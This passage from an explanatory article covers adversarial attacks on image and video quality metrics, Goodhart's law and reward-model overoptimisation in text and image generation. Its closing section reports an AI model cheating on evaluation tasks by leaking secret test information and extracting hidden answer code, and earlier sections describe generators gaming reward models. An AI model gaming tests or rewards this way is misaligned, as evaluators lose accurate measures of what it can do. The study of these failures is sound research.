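| Mirroring | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.72 | not tested |
| Imitation JPEG with a gradient | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Random noise | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| DiffPure (a diffusion model) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Mirroring the image works very well against an attacker who doesn't expect it, presumably because the pattern no longer lines up with the picture as the network processes it. If the attacker expects it and makes the pattern for the mirrored image, the correlation drops to 0.36. Defences with some randomness work better against such an attacker. Blur fails against both kinds of attacker and greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Results varied widely between metrics and attacks, so small differences in the table mean little. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality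 metrics* (2024), a related study, describes attack and defence as an eternal race.

In adversarial training, the developer adds attacked images to the metric's training data. Each attacked image needs a score, but the attack has made it slightly worse, so the old rating is too high, and nobody has rated the new version. Gushchin and colleagues lowered the ratings by formula, and a reduction based on SSIM worked better than one based on LPIPS. They were able to train only two of the seven metrics this way. According to *Robustness as Architecture*, adversarial training takes much longer and protects only against the kinds of attack it included.

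### Certified bounds

A certified defence gives a mathematical limit on how far a score can move if the picture changes by less than a stated amount. The usual approach is to add random noise to many copies of the picture, score each copy and take the median. A small change to the picture hardly alters the noisy copies as a whole, which limits how far the median can move.

The guarantees cover only small changes. In the tests by Gushchin and colleagues, several methods could guarantee that an image would stay in the same one of twelve quality classes within a radius of about 0.19. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that covers a change of one brightness level in about 2,350 of the image's 589,824 values. The faint pattern in the invented example changes all of them.

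Noise also hides the artefacts that the metric is supposed to measure. *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on three no-reference metrics. With plain median smoothing, the average rank correlation with viewers' ratings fell from 0.66 at the lowest noise level to about zero at the highest. With the best earlier method, which cleans the noisy copies before scoring them, it fell from 0.86 to 0.70. The paper's own method adds the noise to the features that the network extracts from the picture instead of to the picture itself, and its correlation was 0.91 at all three noise levels.

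That is a real advance in accuracy, but the comparison is uneven because the same amount of noise doesn't give the same protection in the features as in the pixels. The new bound also isn't a strict guarantee, since it approximates the network as linear near each image. Computing it takes about 7 seconds for a small image, and in 1.5% of cases the program returns no bound.

Without the bound, the program takes only 33 milliseconds. Shumitskaya and colleagues tried it on 100 images with attacks much stronger than the bound covers. The attacks raised KonCept's scores by up to 60% without the defence, but with it the scores fell, as they should have. However, the attack patterns were apparently made for the undefended metric, and mirroring also looked good when tested that way.

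### Scorers built on language models

Some newer quality scorers use multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text. Most follow a design called Q-Align. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) explains that the model learns to assign each picture to one of a few quality levels, and the program averages the levels, weighted by the model's probability for each. A picture with a 60% probability of level 4 and 40% of level 5 scores 4.4. Like older networks, these scorers have a gradient that an attacker could follow, because the probabilities vary with the pixels.

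There seems to be no published attack on Q-Align or its relatives. The nearest evidence is from *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which tested general-purpose models as judges of generated images. The judges were highly vulnerable to changes that people can't see, even though the attacker controlled only the image and not the judge's instructions. Simple adaptations of existing attacks worked, but often only to a limited extent, because the questions used in judging differ so much. Wang and colleagues count a picture's match with a text description as part of its quality, so their results don't carry over directly to scoring compression damage. The results still make it unlikely that a larger, more general model is safe by default.

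### From the worst case to ordinary video

There is no reason to expect an encoder's rounding errors to line up with the gradient of a metric that the encoder never computes. In the invented example, the pattern that did line up moved the score nearly 800 times as far as random noise did. Compression errors aren't random noise, and a good metric should lower its score for them. But a gain of 59 points under attack is a very poor guide to the error to expect on an ordinary clip.

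Compression can also destroy a pattern. In tests by Gushchin and colleagues, attacks shifted scores by an average of 60% of the metric's range, but by only 11% after the images had gone through JPEG. When the attack used the imitation JPEG to allow for compression, the shift was 32%. The fixed patterns for video raised four metrics' scores even after H.264 compression. Compressing pictures therefore gives some accidental protection, but an attacker who allows for compression can partly get around it.

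Worst-case results are more relevant to training, because a network with the metric in its loss follows the same gradient as an attacker. But no study seems to have checked whether a metric's rank in an attack benchmark predicts how much ordinary tuning inflates its scores. Rankings change even between types of attack, so a good rank is weak evidence of safety. A result as bad as FPR's is still a good reason not to train a network on that metric. MDTVSFA is harder to judge because it is accurate but vulnerable to a fixed pattern. The accuracy matters more for a service monitoring its own encodes, but the organiser of a codec contest has to allow for the pattern because entrants can download the metric.

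## Learned reward models: the same pattern in text and image generation

Developers of chatbots and image generators also optimise a learned score in place of people's judgements. The score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Developers show people two answers to the same question, or two pictures made from the same written description (the prompt), and record which one they choose. The network gives each output a number *r*, its reward, and training adjusts the network until the rewards fit the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model from the viewer tests, with e<sup>*r*</sup> as each output's strength. If one output's reward is 1 higher than the other's, people should choose it 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88%.

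The developers then train the generator to earn high rewards. A reward model has no original to compare with, so it works much like a no-reference metric. Researchers call gaming a reward model "reward hacking". *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines this for images as rewards rising while people judge the pictures to be worse.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

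In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which quotes him, describes the effect as optimisation amplifying small differences between what we ask for and what we want. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four can occur in video quality:

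- Regressional: the score matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the top score partly means choosing a lucky error. An engineer who keeps the best of fifty encodes by VMAF will tend to keep one that VMAF slightly overrates.
- Extremal: the relationship between score and goal changes at extreme values. A sharpening filter can push VMAF's detail feature above 1, a range that its training clips rarely reached and where the score climbs steeply.
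- Causal: score and goal go together without one causing the other. Crisp edges and good quality both come from a high bitrate, but crisping the edges of a low-bitrate encode doesn't bring back its lost texture.
- Adversarial: someone games the score on purpose. An entrant in a codec contest could download the metric and build in a filter that raises it.

The regressional variant wastes effort but need not do harm. Suppose that a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that each extra point of score then brings, on average,

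Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of quality. With variances of 9 and 3, that is 0.75 points, however high the score goes. For quality to fall, there must be another mechanism or a different kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. This decides whether optimising too hard is merely useless, which they call the weak law, or harmful, the strong law. Very large errors do occur in learned metrics, including the frozen imitation of VMAF.

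### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, at OpenAI, made the first systematic measurement of over-optimisation in reward models. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels as proxies for the gold model.

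They optimised a language model's answers for a proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the KL divergence, which compares how probable the optimised and original models make each answer. It is zero if nothing has changed. Its square root is the distance *d*, which for best-of-*n* depends only on *n*:

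*d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Choosing from 1,000 answers gives a distance of 2.4, and choosing from 60,000 gives 3.2. If *R* is the gain in gold score over the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss. As an example, take best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.1, and assume that the proxy score rises by one point per unit of distance. (In the experiments it rose roughly, though not exactly, in a straight line.)

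| Distance | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at a distance of 5 and falls back to zero at 10. At that point the answers are on average no better than before optimisation, although the proxy score is double what it was at 5. I chose these coefficients for easy arithmetic. Reaching a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question, so the true reward would decline at realistic values of *n* only if β were larger relative to α.

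The reinforcement-learning formula curves downward more gradually. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at a distance of 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. They tested the best-of-*n* formula more strictly. They chose it using at most 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tried 60,000.

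Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model had less to gain because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues link α to the regressional variant and β mostly to the extremal one. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after added length stops improving the answers.

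The gold model is itself a learned approximation of people's preferences. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors, and the experiment can't detect a fault that both miss. The measured loss is therefore the gap between two reward models, and it doesn't include any gap between the gold model and people's actual preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion from a different model family, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

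√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence. The fit was very close, with an R² of 97 to 99%. Moving further from the original model therefore helps only until *K* reaches about ln *M*, and extra labels raise that ceiling very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √ln *M* by just 12%.

Aouad and colleagues also cite later work that found the same rise and fall when a language model learns directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Other studies they cite found that cautious scoring and combining several reward models reduced the harm. The basic pattern has held up well, but Aouad and colleagues again use a model's score as the ground truth, so the exact curve for human judges is less certain than the close fit suggests.

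### What image generators do for a higher score

Researchers trained image reward models such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward on people's choices between generated pictures. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard reward models put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions with people in them. In one example, the prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. After 500 training steps with HPSv3 as the reward, the generator added a person, and the picture still scored highly.

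*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports the same unrequested people, along with a drift towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style. PickScore, which the researchers didn't use in training, rose with the training reward at first but later stalled or fell, much as the gold score did in the experiments on text.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on several rewards. Training on HPS made the pictures vivid and then oversaturated. Training on an object detector, which rewards pictures where it finds the requested objects, made the scenes simpler and less varied. Under every reward, the generator produced structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

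To find out why, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as faulty. A reward model got a point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MANIQA | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% |
| HPS | 53% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |

With this many pairs, the result for HPS is indistinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give. MANIQA, which had the lowest average gain in the attack benchmark for no-reference metrics, scored the faulty image higher in most pairs. Training on such a reward does little to stop the generator from producing extra limbs.

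Checking a reward model against other metrics doesn't always reveal the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts. With HPSv2 as the reward, the pictures became severely oversaturated from about step 160 while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, they drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The researchers noticed both changes by looking at the pictures. After the HPSv2 training, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score were all slightly higher than before, though none had been used in training. Only the scores on prompt-following tests fell, one of them from 61.3 to 58.8 out of 100.

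### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the generator moves away from its starting version, and the usual measure of that change is again the KL divergence.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such a penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards: one for showing the right objects in the right arrangement, one for putting the right text on a sign in the picture, and PickScore. The paper measured side effects with metrics not used in training, including DeQA for image quality and ImageReward for preference.

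| Reward | Penalty | Task score (before → after) | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | no | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | no | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

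On the object and text tasks, the penalty prevented nearly all the damage to quality and barely lowered the task score. With PickScore as the reward, the quality metrics held up even without the penalty, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. Metrics that score each picture separately can't detect this loss of variety. The penalty preserved the variety, though reward hacking still occurred on some prompts.

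Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping, because a penalised generator reaches the same task score if it trains for longer. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite for text, where the penalty affected the gold score just as early stopping would, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. The rewards may explain the difference. An object detector checks for something definite, and optimising for its score harms qualities it doesn't measure, which a penalty can protect. In the text experiments, the proxy was inaccurate even for the quality it was supposed to measure.

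Evidence from viewers is scarcer. *GDRO* (2026) reports a user study comparing the original FLUX.1 with several versions trained with Flow-GRPO, in which general image quality fell as training raised the reward. Some pictures with full marks had lost most of their detail. The text reward also gave only half marks to lettering that people could read but that was too slanted for the text-recognition software. Other viewer tests are very small. The one in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used 30 prompts and a single judge, who was one of the paper's authors.

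### Combined rewards, win rates and fresh labels

Adding a second reward helps only partly, and it can't correct a fault that neither reward detects. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, supplementing HPSv2 with a reward for matching the prompt reduced the oversaturation but didn't remove it. Hong and colleagues got steadier gains from combining HPS with an object detector, but the colours were still too strong and the structural faults remained.

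Wang and colleagues instead changed how the training uses the scores. In GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in both their study and *Flow-GRPO*, the program generates a group of pictures for each prompt and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more probable. Four pictures with rewards of 0.301, 0.302, 0.303 and 0.304 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as four pictures with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Tiny differences, which may only be errors in the reward model, therefore count as much as large ones. The researchers call this an "illusory advantage".

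Their method compares the pictures in pairs and uses each picture's win rate as its reward. They attribute the improvement to the wider spread of win rates, but the program also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so the four nearly equal pictures would get the same advantages as before. A likelier reason is that a win rate doesn't depend on how large the winning margins are. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above the others can get an advantage of about 2.6 from its raw score but only about 1.5 from its win rate. An extremely dark picture with a very high score therefore gets no more reward than one that barely wins.

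In a control experiment, converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates removed most of the dark drift, which supports the change of method. But the score on the researchers' prompt-following benchmark rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. The full method, which uses a different model to judge the pairs, reached 69.5, so most of the benchmark gain seems to come from the better judge.

Fresh human labels address the cause more directly, because they teach the reward model about the outputs that optimisation has produced. The formula for reinforcement learning allows a rough prediction. If developers split the training into *k* equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the gain at a given distance increases by

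β*d* ln *k*

In the earlier example, where one round could gain at most 1.36, two rounds could gain 2.72. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues derived it but didn't test it, and they expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short.

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward with only about 200 generated images, labelled as faulty or clean. They searched automatically for a way to word a question so that an existing vision-language model could tell the two kinds apart. ArtifactReward picked the clean image in 80% of the 202 pairs. Training the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on HPS alone lowered its realism score from 0.55 to 0.47, but training on both HPS and ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66.

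Those realism scores come from GPT-4o, not human viewers. GPT-4o rated the 1-billion-parameter version's pictures as more realistic after training on HPS alone, even though the researchers saw clear structural faults in them. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but the sample images in the paper support the claim that realism improved.

### How far the parallel with video metrics holds

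In both fields, developers fit a model to ratings of one kind of material, and optimisation then produces a different kind. For VMAF, the new material was sharpened video. For an image reward model, it is pictures from a generator tuned to that model, which was trained on pictures from earlier generators. Contrast and sharp detail raise the score in both cases, presumably because they usually came with better pictures in the rated examples.

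A full-reference metric can compare a picture with the original, but a reward model has no original to use. NEG mode can cap the credit for contrast because the original shows how much contrast there should be. No such reference exists for an invented picture or an answer to an open question. Penalizing a generator for drifting from its starting version is a partial substitute, but it ties the generator to that version's faults too, so it can hold back real improvements.

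Generators can also change a picture in far more ways than a filter can. An unsharp mask has two settings, and an engineer can guess what overdoing either will do to the picture. Janus-Pro has at least a billion adjustable parameters, and training can change a picture's subject, its style or the number of people in it, so the side effects are much harder to predict. The networks that prepare or restore video fall between filters and generators in how much they can change.

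People can usually judge a picture in seconds, but checking a long answer may require expert knowledge. Gao and colleagues warn that labellers may choose outputs that only appear to be what they want, and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More labels of that kind would reinforce the error. Even with pictures, a viewer who sees one at a time can't tell that a generator makes them all in the same style.

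New labels are much easier to get from a program than from people. ProxIQA could retrain its imitation of VMAF at every step because VMAF takes little compute to run, while labels for a reward model take people's time.

Gao and colleagues tracked the gold score from improvement to decline. The viewer tests of video filters and pre-processors described earlier compared only one or a few settings, so they can show a higher score without a better picture, but not the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm.

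### A score that depends on how cheating counts

A language model can also game a score during a test, after its training is over. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

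METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Gao and colleagues considered their language models too weak to manipulate a proxy in this way, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could.

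The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for tasks it didn't solve as intended. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be wrong. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI.
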